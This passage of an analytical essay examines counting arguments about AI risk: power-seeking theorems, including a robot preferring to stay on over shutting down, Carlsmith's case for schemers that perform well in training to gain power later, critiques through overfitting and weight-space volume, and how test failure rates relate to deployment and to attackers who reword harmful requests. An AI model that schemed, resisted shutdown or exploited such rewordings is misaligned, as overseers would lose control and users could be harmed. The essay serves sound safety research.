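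He admits that real choices rarely look like this, because each option usually closes off something that another leaves open. Power based on permuted copies applies to more choices but gives weaker results. In one of his examples, going up gives outcomes 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Going down lets the agent choose between two lotteries, with probabilities 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 or 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. Swapping outcomes 1 and 2 turns the lottery from going up into the first of these, so going down gives more power in the sense of the table's third row. But an agent goes up if it prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2 and down if it prefers outcome 2, so a random agent is equally likely to do either.

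Tarsney also proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict which one a random agent is more likely to choose. His proof works for three or more outcomes. In an example with ten outcomes, an agent in one position can rule out any one outcome, and the other nine each get probability 1/9. In the other position, the agent can raise any one outcome to a probability of 3/12, and the other nine each get 1/12.

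- An agent that is easy to please values nine outcomes at 1 and one at 0. It expects a utility of 1 in the first position and 11/12 in the second.
- An agent that is hard to please values one outcome at 1 and nine at 0. It expects 1/9 in the first position and 1/4 in the second.

A symmetric distribution can make nearly all agents easy to please, or nearly all of them hard to please, and still satisfy regularity by giving every other kind of agent a tiny probability. So a random agent almost certainly picks the first position under one allowed distribution and the second under another. In Turner and colleagues' terms, different orbits favour different options, so neither is favoured "for most" reward functions. Treating all outcomes alike therefore doesn't always remove the need to choose a measure.

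The results are more predictive for agents that could get *absolute power*, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No expected utility maximiser would prefer any other position, and near-absolute power is nearly as attractive. Tarsney thinks the thesis may be much less informative about AIs in a world of many competing agents, where nobody comes close to absolute power and seeking it means giving up a lot.

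He doesn't claim that the goals of real AIs will be random or nearly random. He also doesn't define power so that one person's power has to reduce anyone else's. If everyone in a group of friends would accept any pizza topping another suggested, each of them has absolute power over the pizza. If they want different toppings and won't give way, they can't all have that power.

### Random desires

Gallow also draws an agent's desires at random but reaches a more sceptical conclusion. His agent, Sia, gives each of finitely many possible worlds a number for how well it satisfies her desires. A world can include the whole of history. Gallow draws these numbers independently, from distributions that have the same average and are symmetric around it.

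Unlike Tarsney, Gallow assumes that Sia can care about which act she performs as well as its results. In the robot example, shutting down now and shutting down later would be different worlds with independent values. Staying on then doesn't include everything that shutting down offers, so the argument from inclusion doesn't apply. Gallow considers this realistic, because an AI that loves calculating digits of pi might not want to take time off to acquire power.

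His first result is that for any two acts, random desires are equally likely to favour either. With n acts available, each has a probability of at least 1/2^(n−1) of being the best, which is 25% for three acts and 12.5% for four. But Gallow also finds three biases:

- *Leaving less to chance.* Here he adds the assumption that the numbers come from one normal distribution. Suppose two acts each lead to one particular world, and a third leads to any of a hundred worlds with equal probability. The value of the third act is an average of a hundred numbers, so it is seldom very high or very low. It is the best of the three only about 25% of the time, against about 37% for each of the others.
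- *Keeping one's desires.* If Sia keeps her desires, she can choose between a and b. If she changes them, her new desires will make her choose a. Keeping them gives her the better of two worlds, against one world if she changes them. If the values come from the same distribution, she keeps her desires two thirds of the time, for the same reason that four of six rankings favoured staying on.
- *Having more choices later.* If Sia can take one of ten prizes on successive days, and can take only one, the first prize is the best only a tenth of the time. So she usually waits.

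Gallow denies that these biases amount to a drive for survival or resources. In one of his examples, Sia can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If she survives, she gets the same choice again. The bias towards later choices makes her likely to play, because playing may lead to more choices. He also stresses that a bias can make an act more likely than its alternatives without making it likely. People asked to name a number up to a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but few will say either. He concludes that the thesis contains some truth but is mostly false, and that it doesn't show that catastrophe is the default result of building a superintelligence.

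One objection is that Gallow's models leave out the actions the thesis is about. Acquiring resources or better technology is useful because it makes later actions more effective, and the result about pairs of acts doesn't capture this. When Gallow applies that result to sequences of choices, he compares two complete plans. Nearly all the best plans can begin with the same step even if, for any two plans, each is equally likely to be better than the other. In the example with prizes, nine of the ten plans begin by waiting.

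The third bias covers that example, but only because waiting leads to more choices. Suppose instead that Sia has a thousand settings to choose from whether or not she first upgrades her tools. The settings lead to a thousand very different worlds if she upgrades, but all lead to nearly the same world if she doesn't. If she values similar worlds similarly, upgrading lets her pick the best of a thousand values, while not upgrading leaves her with roughly one, so she upgrades about 99.9% of the time. If the values of all worlds were independent, as Gallow assumes, she would upgrade only half the time.

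So the even odds come partly from the assumption of independence, which is implausible for worlds that differ only in detail. This is a good objection to the claim that random desires generally give no reason to acquire resources. But it relies on a judgement about which worlds are similar, and the upgrade in the example is free and reliable. Gallow points out that an agent that enhances its own mind may make its future less predictable, and the first bias he describes is against acts that leave more to chance. Which effect is larger in a realistic case depends on the details. Gallow says he knows of no natural way to spread probability over decisions, as he does for desires.

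### Infinitely many outcomes

Turner and colleagues, Tarsney and Gallow all assume finitely many states, outcomes or worlds. Without that assumption, permutation counting shows much less. Suppose we number an AI's possible outcomes 1, 2, 3 and so on, and it can reach any multiple of a million by shutting down and any other number by staying on. These two infinite sets can be swapped one for one, as in Norton's renumbered lottery, so each option contains a copy of the other. The argument that one option wins "for most" reward functions then works equally well for either option. Counting doesn't break the tie, because a reward function that rewards only one outcome has infinitely many permutations in favour of each option.

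Symmetric probabilities don't favor staying on over shutting down either. If exactly one outcome is best, and each is equally likely to be it, we have the infinite fair lottery again, which countable additivity rules out. We can avoid the lottery by drawing each outcome's utility independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. Then, with probability 1, there is no best outcome, but staying on and shutting down both allow outcomes with utilities as close to 1 as we like, so the AI can do equally well either way.

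The same happens under every symmetric, countably additive distribution, because de Finetti proved that any such distribution over an infinite sequence is a mixture of independent draws. Two options with infinitely many outcomes each therefore tie with probability 1, even if one seems to have 999,999 times as many outcomes as the other.

If each outcome's utility is drawn independently from the same uniform distribution, the AI prefers staying on with probability 1 when we describe shutdown as a single outcome and staying on as infinitely many. If we then divide shutdown into infinitely many outcomes that the AI can choose between, the two options tie.

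We could try to recover a fraction by repeatedly subdividing a finite set of outcomes. At each stage, the share of rankings that favour staying on is m/(m + k), as with the parking bays. But we can make this share tend to any number from 0 to 1 by choosing how fast to divide each side, much as we can by reordering a list. If we stop at some finite stage, such as the distinctions that a particular AI's sensors can make, the theorems apply again. The share then depends on where we stop, and whether it predicts anything depends on whether the AI's goals treat those distinctions alike.

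## Claims about most trained models

The power-seeking theorems count the goals an AI might have and leave out how developers train it. A narrower argument counts only the models that perform well in training. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) examines whether that argument is a reason to expect schemers.

### Carlsmith's two arguments

Suppose a developer rewards a model for collecting gold coins during an *episode*, which is roughly the period over which training pushes the model to do well. Carlsmith distinguishes four kinds of model that would get a high reward:

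- a model that wants gold coins during the episode, as the developer intended
- a model that wants something closely correlated with them, such as round gold objects
- a model that wants the reward itself
- a schemer, which wants something beyond the episode and does well in training to gain power for later

What he calls the "strict counting argument" then runs:

1. A non-schemer needs a fairly specific goal to get a high reward.
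2. A schemer can get a high reward with almost any goal that extends beyond the episode, such as paperclips, staples or happiness for all time.
3. So there are more high-reward schemers than high-reward non-schemers.
4. So, other things equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

The second premise assumes that scheming is a good way to gain power. In the usual story, a schemer performs well so that training won't change its goals. Carlsmith is unsure this would work, because training might keep changing the goals anyway. He also notes in a footnote that the space of goals seems infinite, so the third premise needs a measure and not just a count.

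He mainly doubts the last step, which treats all high-reward models as equally likely products of training. He compares this to guessing where Bob had dinner. If Bob's area has ten Chinese restaurants, one Mexican and one Thai, weighting each restaurant equally gives an 83% probability that he ate Chinese food. But Bob may prefer Mexican food. Someone who doesn't know his tastes might weight each cuisine equally instead, which lowers the probability to 33%. Similarly, weighting the four kinds of model equally would give schemers a probability of 25%, and weighting "schemer" and "non-schemer" equally would give them 50%.

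Carlsmith also warns against ignoring how strongly training selects. Almost no arrangement of car parts is a working car, but factories still build working cars. Suppose there are 2^100 schemer-like goals for every other goal, and each training step can halve the remaining possibilities. A hundred steps would then be enough to overcome the ratio, and a large training run may have more than a million. But the steps have to remove schemers in particular, because a step that removes half of the schemers and half of the non-schemers leaves the ratio unchanged.

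Carlsmith gives the most weight to the "hazy counting argument". He reasons that a model could end up as a schemer in "lots of ways" and still get a high reward, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is a good reason to think that training avoids schemers. He admits that this is unprincipled. The number of ways still matters to him, because he wouldn't give much weight to the possibility that a model performs well in pursuit of a single odd goal, such as getting its developers a raise.

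We could make the hazy argument more precise by assigning a probability to the hypothesis that training picks each kind of high-reward model roughly in proportion to its number. Suppose someone gives this hypothesis a 20% chance and has no opinion about what happens otherwise. If schemers outnumber non-schemers by a thousand to one, the probability of a schemer is at least 0.2 × 1,000/1,001, or just under 20%. Raising the ratio to 2^100 to one barely increases this minimum. Beyond a modest majority, the ratio hardly matters, and the 20% has to come from something other than counting models.

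Carlsmith's own estimate is about 25% for a goal-directed model that understands its situation, is somewhat better than humans and was trained by standard methods on varied, long tasks. He presents this as a rough judgement based on many considerations besides counting.

### The same argument about overfitting

*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* replies with a parody about overfitting, which is when a network gets its training examples right but fails on new ones. A network that generalises has to compute a fairly specific function, whereas one that overfits can do almost anything on new inputs. There are therefore "more" networks that overfit, and by the same reasoning we should expect training to produce one.

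Belrose and Pope work out the numbers for a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples and generalised to new problems. If each number can be anything from 0 to 9,999, there are 100,000,000 possible problems and 19,999 possible sums, which gives 19,999^100,000,000 ways to assign an answer to every problem. Fixing the 992 training answers leaves 19,999^99,999,008, or about 10^430,096,561. They report that the share of these functions with more than 50% accuracy on new problems was too small for their software to compute. Calculated with logarithms, it is roughly one in 10^185,000,000.

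The count also conflicts with the finding that wider networks usually generalise better, since it implies that bigger networks should do worse because they can represent more bad functions. Networks can fit their training data and still generalise badly. Tom Goldstein and colleagues showed this by adding a term to the training objective that rewarded a network for failing on held-out examples. These "poisoned" networks had near-perfect training accuracy but scored below 53% on a test where guessing gives 50%. Ordinary training got 98.5%, even though many of the bad networks were close by in weight space.

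Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference. Coins and dice seem to support it only because people make them to be fair. If we applied it to the orientation of a die, we would expect dice to come to rest on their corners. If we applied it to "either it happens or it doesn't", everything would have a probability of 50%. They think the hazy argument fails too, because the same reasoning would have given substantial weight to overfitting, since there are "lots of ways" to overfit. They estimate that the probability of scheming emerging spontaneously is perhaps 0.1%.

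The parody refutes the inference from "most functions that fit the data have property X" to "training will produce a function with X". But it doesn't justify the 0.1% figure, because a bad argument for scheming isn't evidence against scheming. The case for that figure relies on claims about what networks learn easily. One is that networks favour functions whose outputs change little when the input changes, while a schemer has to change its behaviour dramatically when it notices subtle signs that it could escape. This is relevant evidence but seems far from decisive, since language models already give very different answers to questions that differ by one word.

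In his response to the post, Carlsmith accepted that hazy reasoning would have led people to give overfitting substantial weight before anyone had run the experiments, and he didn't think this would have been a mistake. Suppose Bob's city has a thousand cinemas and a hundred golf courses, and he played golf last week. This tells us little about whether he then chose one of the city's thousand Chinese restaurants or one of its hundred Mexican ones. Carlsmith also asked what his critics would say about a town of a thousand people, one of whom is a murderer. Most of us would suspect each person about equally, even though nobody set up the town to make everyone equally likely to be the murderer.

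The comparison with golf is a little too generous, because the same training process produces both generalisation and goals. But he is right that the connection between them needs explaining. If training favours models that behave on new tasks as they did on old ones, a schemer may well be one of them, because it keeps performing well until it sees an opportunity.

### Counting programs

Evan Hubinger answered that the parody should count programs rather than functions. There may be only one function that continues a straight line, but many programs compute it, because we can add comments or other useless bits to the shortest one. In effect, he was appealing to the universal prior, which gives a program of n bits a weight of 2^-n.

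For addition, a program that looks up the 992 training answers has to store them, which takes about 14 bits each, or 14,000 in total. If it also stores k bits of arbitrary answers to other problems, there are 2^k such programs, each with a weight of 2^-(14,000 + k), so their total weight is 2^-14,000 however large k is. If a program that adds takes 500 bits, it has 2^13,500 times that total weight, so this measure predicts generalisation.

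A program that adds correctly except when the first number is 1,234 would probably fit all 992 training examples, and the exception might add only 40 bits to its length. The program measure therefore penalises wholesale memorising far more than a small, simple exception. A schemer is more like the adder with an exception than like the look-up table, because it behaves well unless one condition holds, and that condition may be fairly short to describe. The failure of the overfitting argument is therefore weaker evidence about scheming than it might seem from the two arguments' shared form.

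One commenter under the post calls counting and simplicity "two sides of the same coin". A list of all the goals that a schemer could have is long, but "pick any goal" is a short instruction. We can turn this into an inequality:

- Let a schemer need a bits of machinery, plus k bits that can specify any goal. There are 2^k such schemers, and together they weigh 2^-a.
- Let a helpful model need b bits of machinery, plus h bits that specify helpfulness. It weighs 2^-(b + h).

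Schemers have more weight if the extra machinery for scheming (a − b) takes fewer bits than specifying helpfulness (h), regardless of how many goals are possible.

Carlsmith roughly estimates h. If a model already represents 2^50 concepts, an efficient code needs at most 50 bits on average to point to one of them, so pointing to something simpler than helpfulness may save very little. He also compares the resources needed for a complex goal and for scheming, as shares of what the model has. Representing a complex concept might take a millionth of a trillion-parameter model's capacity. Working out that it benefits from performing well might take ten of the 10,000 steps the model can do in sequence, or a thousandth. He calls this a toy calculation, but concludes that schemers probably use more resources on the extra reasoning than they save by having simpler goals.

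The universal prior also can't settle a difference of tens of bits, because the choice of universal machine can change the weights it assigns by more than that. Belrose and Pope object that neural networks look nothing like this idealised form of prediction. Someone who uses the prior to predict training has to explain why those weights should apply to neural networks.

### Counting weights

Other participants in the dispute wanted to count settings of a network's weights, using the distribution from which programmers draw the initial weights as the measure. Its advantages are that developers actually use it and that it accounts for some functions having far more settings than others. Hubinger accepted this measure in principle but said that nobody understands weight space well enough to do the count. Belrose agreed, though she wouldn't call it a counting argument, because the programmers'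 distribution makes a principle of indifference unnecessary.

Despite the tone of the exchange, both sides rejected a uniform distribution over functions. Hubinger complained that he had never proposed one. His critics pointed to a talk in which he had said there was essentially one way for a model to share its designer's goals exactly and a huge number of ways to be a schemer. That sounds like a count of functions or goals rather than weight settings, because many settings of the weights compute the same function.

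| What we count | Weighting | Result for addition | Result for scheming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functions that fit the data | All equal | Almost certain to overfit, which is false | No prediction without a way to classify functions as schemers |
| Goals that lead to high reward | All equal | Does not apply | Schemers almost certain |
| Kinds of model | All equal | Overfitting 50% | Schemers 25% or 50%, depending on how we divide the kinds |
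| Programs | 2^-length | Generalises | Depends on the cost of scheming, the cost of specifying the goal and the machine |
| Initial weights | The programmers' distribution | Probably favours generalising | Unknown |

### Whether goals explain behaviour

Someone could accept the parody and still count goals. Huemer's restricted principle of indifference would allow this if goals really explained what an AI does, but Belrose and Pope reject that view, goal realism. According to goal realism, an AI has a "goal slot", and if we swapped the goal in it, the rest of the system would pursue the new one just as well. Belrose and Pope instead defend *goal reductionism*, the view that an AI learns many habits triggered by particular situations, and that calling them a goal is a way of summarising them.

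Belrose and Pope argue that a system that can pursue any goal has to carry information it doesn't need for its actual goal, so training a whole network for particular tasks usually works better. They also argue that an explicit objective inside a system needn't describe what the system does. They imagine a hospital planner that asks a language model for many surgical plans, scores each for the risk of a malpractice suit and picks the one with the lowest score. They expect that asking for more and more plans would eventually produce nonsense that the scorer wrongly rates as low-risk, such as having staff clean the operating room forever, rather than a plot to blackmail the management.

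Their last example comes from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who argued that natural selection can't distinguish frogs that aim at flies from frogs that aim at little black dots, and concluded that something was wrong with Darwinism. Belrose and Pope answer that there is no precise fact about which of the two a frog aims at. Selection only has to produce frogs that behave well in the situations they are likely to meet.

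This answer works well for frogs, but it doesn't remove the worry about AI. Two models might behave alike throughout training but differently once they have a real opportunity to take power. A goal reductionist can worry about this too, because it is a difference in behaviour. Goal reductionism does make it harder to say what we should count, since there may be no list of separate goals to weight equally. Carlsmith thinks explicit goals can explain behaviour in an ordinary sense, as when a person buys a ticket to New York because she wants to go there. If AIs come to plan as people do, he expects the same kind of explanation to fit them.

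### The chance of drawing a trained network

Some researchers have tried to measure the relevant volumes of weight space. Scherlis and Belrose (2025) summarise the earlier work in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*. In 2021 Chris Mingard and colleagues found evidence that gradient descent behaves roughly like Bayesian inference, with random initial networks as the prior. Ping-yeh Chiang and colleagues then tested methods that don't use gradients, including "Guess & Check", which draws random weights until a network fits the training data. On very simple tasks, the networks it found generalised about as well as those from gradient descent.

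Chiang and colleagues proposed the *volume hypothesis*, that networks generalise because good solutions occupy more of weight space than bad ones. Guess & Check, which draws random weights until some fit the data, can't test this for large networks because it would take too long.

Scherlis and Belrose therefore estimate the volume around a network that someone has already trained. The method has four steps:

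1. Take the trained weights as an anchor.
2. Pick a direction in weight space and move away from the anchor until the network's outputs differ too much from the original ones. The limit is an average KL divergence of 0.01 nats, where KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another.
3. Repeat this for many directions and combine the distances into a volume.
4. Weight the volume by the probability distribution of the initial weights, which gives the chance that a random initial network falls in this region.

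The third step is difficult because a few directions dominate the average. With n weights, the ordinary volume is proportional to the average of r^n over all directions, where r is the distance to the boundary. In Scherlis and Belrose's smallest network, which has 4,810 weights, a direction in which the boundary is 10% further away counts about 10^199 times as much. A random sample nearly always misses the directions that contribute most, so the simple estimate is correct on average but almost always far too low. Scherlis and Belrose improve it by sampling more often from directions in which the outputs change slowly. Their estimate is still correct on average and is never negative, so the chance that it is a thousand or more times the true volume is at most one in a thousand. They can therefore treat a larger estimate as a better one.

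For Pythia 31M, a small language model with about 31 million weights, the estimated probability is one in 10^360,000,000. This is smaller than the chance of picking one exact setting of the weights if every 32-bit pattern were equally likely for each weight, which is about one in 10^300,000,000. The estimate may still be too low, and the distribution of initial weights presumably gives very little probability to some of the large values that training produces. Either way, the number depends on the measure as well as the model. It also depends on the threshold, because the region's volume grows roughly as the threshold to the power n/2, where n is the number of weights. Doubling the threshold to 0.02 nats would make the region about 10^4,700,000 times as probable.

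Comparisons between networks are more informative. Scherlis and Belrose trained an image classifier with 3.4 million weights in the ordinary way, and a poisoned version that did well on the training data but badly on new images. By the end of training, the poisoned network had the smaller volume, even when they measured volume only on ordinary training images, where the two networks behaved indistinguishably. The poisoned network had the larger volume for much of training, until it began to overfit after about 30,000 steps. The volume around Pythia shrank throughout training, as one would expect if a network that has learned more takes more information to specify.

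### What volume predicts

Developers can train a network like Pythia 31M whenever they like, although randomly drawn weights would essentially never produce one. So a set of networks' tiny share of weight space is no evidence that training will miss the set. The commenter who expected only a "vanishingly small" fraction of superintelligent weight settings to be friendly may well be right, but that gives no reason to think training will miss the friendly ones.

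Relative volumes could matter more. If schemers and non-schemers fit the training data equally well, and training picks among them in proportion to volume, the ratio of their volumes is the ratio of their probabilities. Both conditions are uncertain. Scherlis and Belrose think the strongest form of the volume hypothesis, that training samples exactly as Bayesian inference would, is probably false for real networks. Within one low-loss region, gradient descent concentrates in some directions much faster than in others. They find it more plausible that training picks between regions in proportion to volume, and they describe their results as broadly consistent with the hypothesis, not as a confirmation. Even in the earlier two-weight network, random draws and gradient descent gave different distributions over the exact fits.

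The volume around one trained network also leaves out other networks that behave the same way. Reordering the units in a layer gives other parameter settings with the same behaviour, and quite different solutions may exist elsewhere. The neighbourhood can also contain networks that we would want to distinguish. Scherlis and Belrose measured Pythia's outputs on 20 passages of text, so two networks that agree on such passages and differ only when they could seize power would count as the same. Their result with poisoned images offers some hope, since the volume revealed a difference that behaviour on the training images did not. They hope such estimates will eventually help to detect scheming, but they did not test any scheming models.

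They also suggest measuring the volume of all the starting points from which training leads to a given behaviour. This is much more relevant to the scheming dispute, because it is almost exactly the probability that training produces the behaviour. However, the probability would apply to only one training set-up, and someone would have to be able to recognise a schemer before measuring how often training produces one.

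### Rare under every reasonable measure

The strongest fallback is to avoid relying on any particular measure. A commenter under the post by Belrose and Pope argues that AIs seem to care about the wrong things on "all measures that seem reasonable". If that is right, friendly goals are rare whether we measure over functions, programs or weights, so we don't need to choose between them.

Supporting this by saying that almost no probability distributions favour friendly goals requires a second measure, over the distributions themselves. Suppose there are 10,000 possible goals and one is friendly. If we choose a distribution in a way that treats all goals alike, the friendly goal's average probability is 1/10,000, so the chance of choosing a distribution that gives it more than 1% is at most one in a hundred. That chance is (99/100)^9,999, or less than one in 10^43, if equal volumes of distributions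 are equally likely. It is one in 10,000 if we instead pick one goal at random and give it all the probability.

So the exact fraction depends on the second measure, and the friendly goal's low average only reflects the assumption that all goals are alike. Someone who doubts that assumption about goals can also doubt it about distributions over goals. The same is true at each higher level, so adding levels never provides an independent reason to expect unfriendliness.

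A defender can avoid the regress by claiming that friendly goals are rare under *every* reasonable measure. This claim doesn't require weighing the measures against each other, but one reasonable exception would refute it. An obvious candidate is the measure defined by a developer's training process, since we don't yet know how large a share friendly goals have under it. If the defender excludes this measure because it contains information about what people want, the claim is then about AIs that nobody has trained.

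The point about information still holds, whatever measure we start with. If a measure gives friendly goals a share of 2^-k, a new measure must give them almost 2^k times as much weight to make them nearly certain. That takes about k bits of information that specifically favours friendliness. The value of k depends on the starting measure and on how we define "friendly". For example, sharing all human values presumably takes more bits than accepting correction from a developer.

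Training supplies a lot of information. Even the 992 addition problems contain about 14,000 bits of answers, far more than a short program for addition needs. A critic commenting on the same post asks why the argument about rarity doesn't also rule out image classifiers, speech synthesis and helpful assistants, which are also rare among possible networks. The proponent can answer that we can test what those systems have learned. If two models give the same answers on every training example, those answers can't distinguish them, and only the biases of the training process can favour one over the other.

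The critic gives an example in which a small change to the training data was enough to teach an agent the intended goal. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on a video game where the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to go right instead of looking for the coin. Moving the coin in a couple of percent of the training episodes fixed this. The agent could have learned countless strange rules that fit the altered levels, but it learned to collect the coin.

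This is good evidence that developers don't have to rule out bad goals one at a time. Varying the coin's position works because an agent that only goes right loses reward when the coin is elsewhere. But a capable schemer would collect the coin wherever it was, as long as it thought doing well in training served its purpose. Carlsmith therefore puts some hope in varied and deliberately difficult training before a model understands its own situation, when a model with a bad goal would still lose reward. He adds that developers may find it hard to tell when that period ends.

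## Fractions of prompts and deployments

A language model can give wrong answers to infinitely many prompts and still have a low probability of giving one. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, prove that for any language model there is a set of correct answers on which it *hallucinates* (gives a wrong answer) infinitely often. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, prove a slightly stronger version, but also prove that training can make the probability of a hallucination as small as we like.

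### Wrong on infinitely many prompts

Xu and colleagues treat a model as a program that gives one output for every input string. A function f, the ground truth, gives the correct output for each string, and the model hallucinates wherever its output differs from f's. They then construct an f that defeats every model on a list:

1. List the models as h0, h1, h2 and so on, and the input strings as s0, s1, s2 and so on.
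2. Let the correct answer to s0 be anything other than h0's answer.
3. Let the correct answer to s1 be anything other than the answers of h0 and h1.
4. Continue in this way, so that the correct answer to each string differs from the answers of all models up to that place in the list.

The model h100 is then wrong on s100 and every later string, so it can be right on at most the first hundred.

Suzuki and colleagues construct a single ground truth on which every computable model fails infinitely often. No program can compute this ground truth, because that program would be a model that never fails. So the theorem shows that such a ground truth exists, but not that the correct answers to people's actual questions are like that. Whether a model hallucinates also depends on which answers count as correct. If "I don't know" is always acceptable, a model that gives only that answer never hallucinates.

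Their reassuring theorem holds for every ground truth, including the hostile one, and for every probability distribution over prompts. It assumes that:

- the training prompts are independent draws from the same distribution as the prompts in later use
- every answer in the training data is acceptable
- there are enough training examples

The training method in the proof is deliberately crude. The model memorises the examples, repeats the stored answer for any prompt it has seen, and returns an empty string for any other. This works because any countably additive probability puts nearly all its weight on finitely many prompts. A large enough training set very probably contains the common prompts, and the others rarely come up.

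The memoriser is still wrong on infinitely many prompts under the hostile ground truth. In the construction by Xu and colleagues, each model is wrong on all but finitely many strings, so its failures have density 1 however we order the strings. But the strings it gets right can have a total probability of 99.9%. The two theorems are compatible only because the probability is countably additive. In de Finetti's fair lottery over all prompts, any finite set of memorised prompts has probability 0, so more training data wouldn't reduce the memoriser's probability of error.

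The number of examples that counts as "enough" can be huge. Suppose users write in 26 letters and a space, and just over 99.5% of their prompts have at most 20 characters. To get the probability of a hallucination below 1% (with 99% confidence), the formula in the proof requires about 10^34 examples. Suzuki and colleagues show that without further assumptions about language, no training method can avoid this kind of exponential growth. They don't think real models need that much data, because real language has structure that a model can learn.

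They conclude that if hallucinations are a practical problem, the cause is the data or the algorithm, not the inevitability theorem. They compare this with information theory, where engineers routinely ignore errors that they can make as improbable as they like. This seems right for errors that matter in proportion to how often they occur. It is less reassuring if a single error could be catastrophic, or if someone is looking for the prompts that cause errors.

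### Some prompt, a test set and real use

"The model fails on some prompts" can mean at least three things:

- *There is a prompt on which the model fails.* One example proves this, and nobody has to choose a measure.
- *The model fails on 2% of a test set.* This requires a list of prompts and a weight for each, usually the same for all.
- *The model fails on 2% of the prompts it gets in use.* This requires the *deployment distribution*, the probabilities with which inputs actually reach the system.

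We can infer from either percentage that a failing prompt exists, but knowing that one exists doesn't let us infer anything about the percentages. To estimate the percentage in real use from the percentage on the test set, we need to know how the test prompts are related to the prompts in real use.

*ERRORQUAKE* (2026) has a table of how many errors of various severities to expect per million queries, for people choosing a language model to deploy. The figures come from about 4,000 test queries, and another language model graded the answers. Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B made between 53,000 and 63,000 severe errors per million queries, about 20 times as many as the best models. These rates are for queries like those in the test. A company whose customers ask easier or harder questions should expect different numbers, and perhaps a different ranking.

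The table lists 0 errors per million for Mistral-Small-24B in the most severe category. With only about 4,000 queries, seeing no errors is consistent with a true rate of up to about 750 per million, by the calculation explained below.

### When someone chooses the prompt

A failure rate averaged over users' prompts is the wrong measure of risk if an attacker can choose the prompt. Suppose a model fails only when a prompt contains a certain 20-token phrase, which no ordinary user would type. Its failure rate in ordinary use is zero, but an attacker who knows the phrase can make it fail every time. The risk from attackers depends on whether they can find a failing prompt, how much effort that takes, and how reliably the prompt works.

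Small changes in wording can make a harmful answer much more likely. Angell and colleagues had the language model Grok-3 reword 309 harmful requests 25 times each, without trying to trick the model that would answer them. For one request, about spreading xenophobic attitudes, they estimated that Llama-3.1-8B would give a harmful answer about once in 8 million attempts. With the most effective of the 25 rewordings, the estimate was 28%. The average over the 25 would be at least 1.1%, but an attacker who has found the most effective one can use it every time.

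Attackers can also repeat a prompt. If it works once in 10,000 attempts, someone who automates 20,000 independent attempts has an 86% chance of at least one success.

The average failure rate can understate the danger from attackers, but the existence of a failing prompt can overstate it, because attackers may be unable to find that prompt. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) gives the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input. Finding an input that produces a particular 256-bit hash is practically impossible, but it's easy to estimate how often random inputs will produce it. Treating the hashes as random gives a probability of 2^-256.

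### What a clean test shows

Suppose a tester draws 10,000 prompts independently from some distribution and the model doesn't fail on any of them. If its true failure rate on that distribution is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)^10,000. This equals 5% when p is about 0.0003, so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3 in 10,000. More generally, the bound after n samples with no failures is about 3/n.

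The 95% means that if the true rate were above 3 in 10,000, fewer than one test in twenty would come out clean. This doesn't imply a 95% probability that the rate is below the bound, because that probability also depends on what we thought before the test.

The samples also have to be independent draws from the population we care about. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026), each model answers 90 prompts 100 times each, for 9,000 answers. The expected number of failures in use is then the failure rate multiplied by the number of queries. If none of the 9,000 answers were a failure, the average failure rate on those 90 prompts would be below about 3.3 in 10,000. But the test covers only 90 prompts, so even if they were a random selection of what users ask, up to about 3.3% of users' prompts could still produce a failure every time.

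The same paper reports that the ratio between two models' failure rates changes with the definition of a failure. Its broader definitions count gibberish or answers to requests the model should have refused as failures, and models differ in how often they produce each.

### From test prompts to users' prompts

Let t(x) be the probability of the prompt x in the test, u(x) its probability in real use, and f(x) the probability that the model fails on it. Then

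failure rate in use = the sum of u(x)f(x) = the sum of t(x) × [u(x)/t(x)] × f(x)

over all prompts, provided that every prompt that occurs in use could also have occurred in the test. If real use gives no prompt more than 100 times its test weight, the ratio in square brackets is at most 100. The failure rate in use is therefore at most 100 times the rate in the test. After 10,000 clean samples, the bound for real use is 100 × 0.0003, or 3%.

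Without a limit on the ratio, there is no bound on the failure rate. Half of all real prompts could be of a kind that the test never includes, and the model could fail on every one of them. A limit above about 3,300 is no better, because the calculation then allows a failure rate of 100%.

A limit of 100 for each individual prompt is also a strong assumption. If users are just 1% more likely than the tester to choose each token of a 1,000-token prompt, the whole prompt is about 21,000 times as likely in use as in the test. We therefore usually have to compare kinds of prompts. Suppose medical questions make up 1% of the test and 50% of real use, but the mix of medical questions is the same in both, and so is the mix of other questions. Then no prompt is more than 50 times as likely in use as in the test, and the bound is 1.5%. It is difficult to show that the mix within each kind is the same.

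This matters most when failures are concentrated in a few kinds of prompt. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) draws its test questions from templates in which the names, drinks, locations and numbers vary. Some combinations of model and template produced no failures, which gave an upper bound of 5.3 failures per million questions. In other cases, the failures clustered at a few values of certain numbers, while the names and drinks made little difference. Suppose a model fails only at one of 100 values that are equally likely in the test. If half of users enter that value, the failure rate in use is 50 times the rate in the test.

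### Failures too rare to sample

Wu and Hilton studied how to estimate failure rates that are far too small to measure by ordinary sampling. They used language models with only one, two or four layers and eight artificial distributions of prompts, such as random Python tokens or random English words, with each token drawn independently. They counted it as a "failure" when the model gave the highest probability to one particular token as the next token.

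To find the true probabilities, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion random prompts. They then picked tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs. They compared two main approaches:

- *Importance sampling.* The tester draws prompts from a different distribution that makes the failure more common, and corrects for this with the same kind of ratio as above. A failing prompt that is 1,000 times as likely in the altered distribution counts as only a thousandth of a failure.
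- *Activation extrapolation.* The tester looks at the model's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally on the way to an answer. In the better version of this method, the tester splits the activations from each of n prompts into two uncorrelated parts. Combining every first part with every second part gives n² artificial cases, and the tester counts how many of them would lead to the failure.

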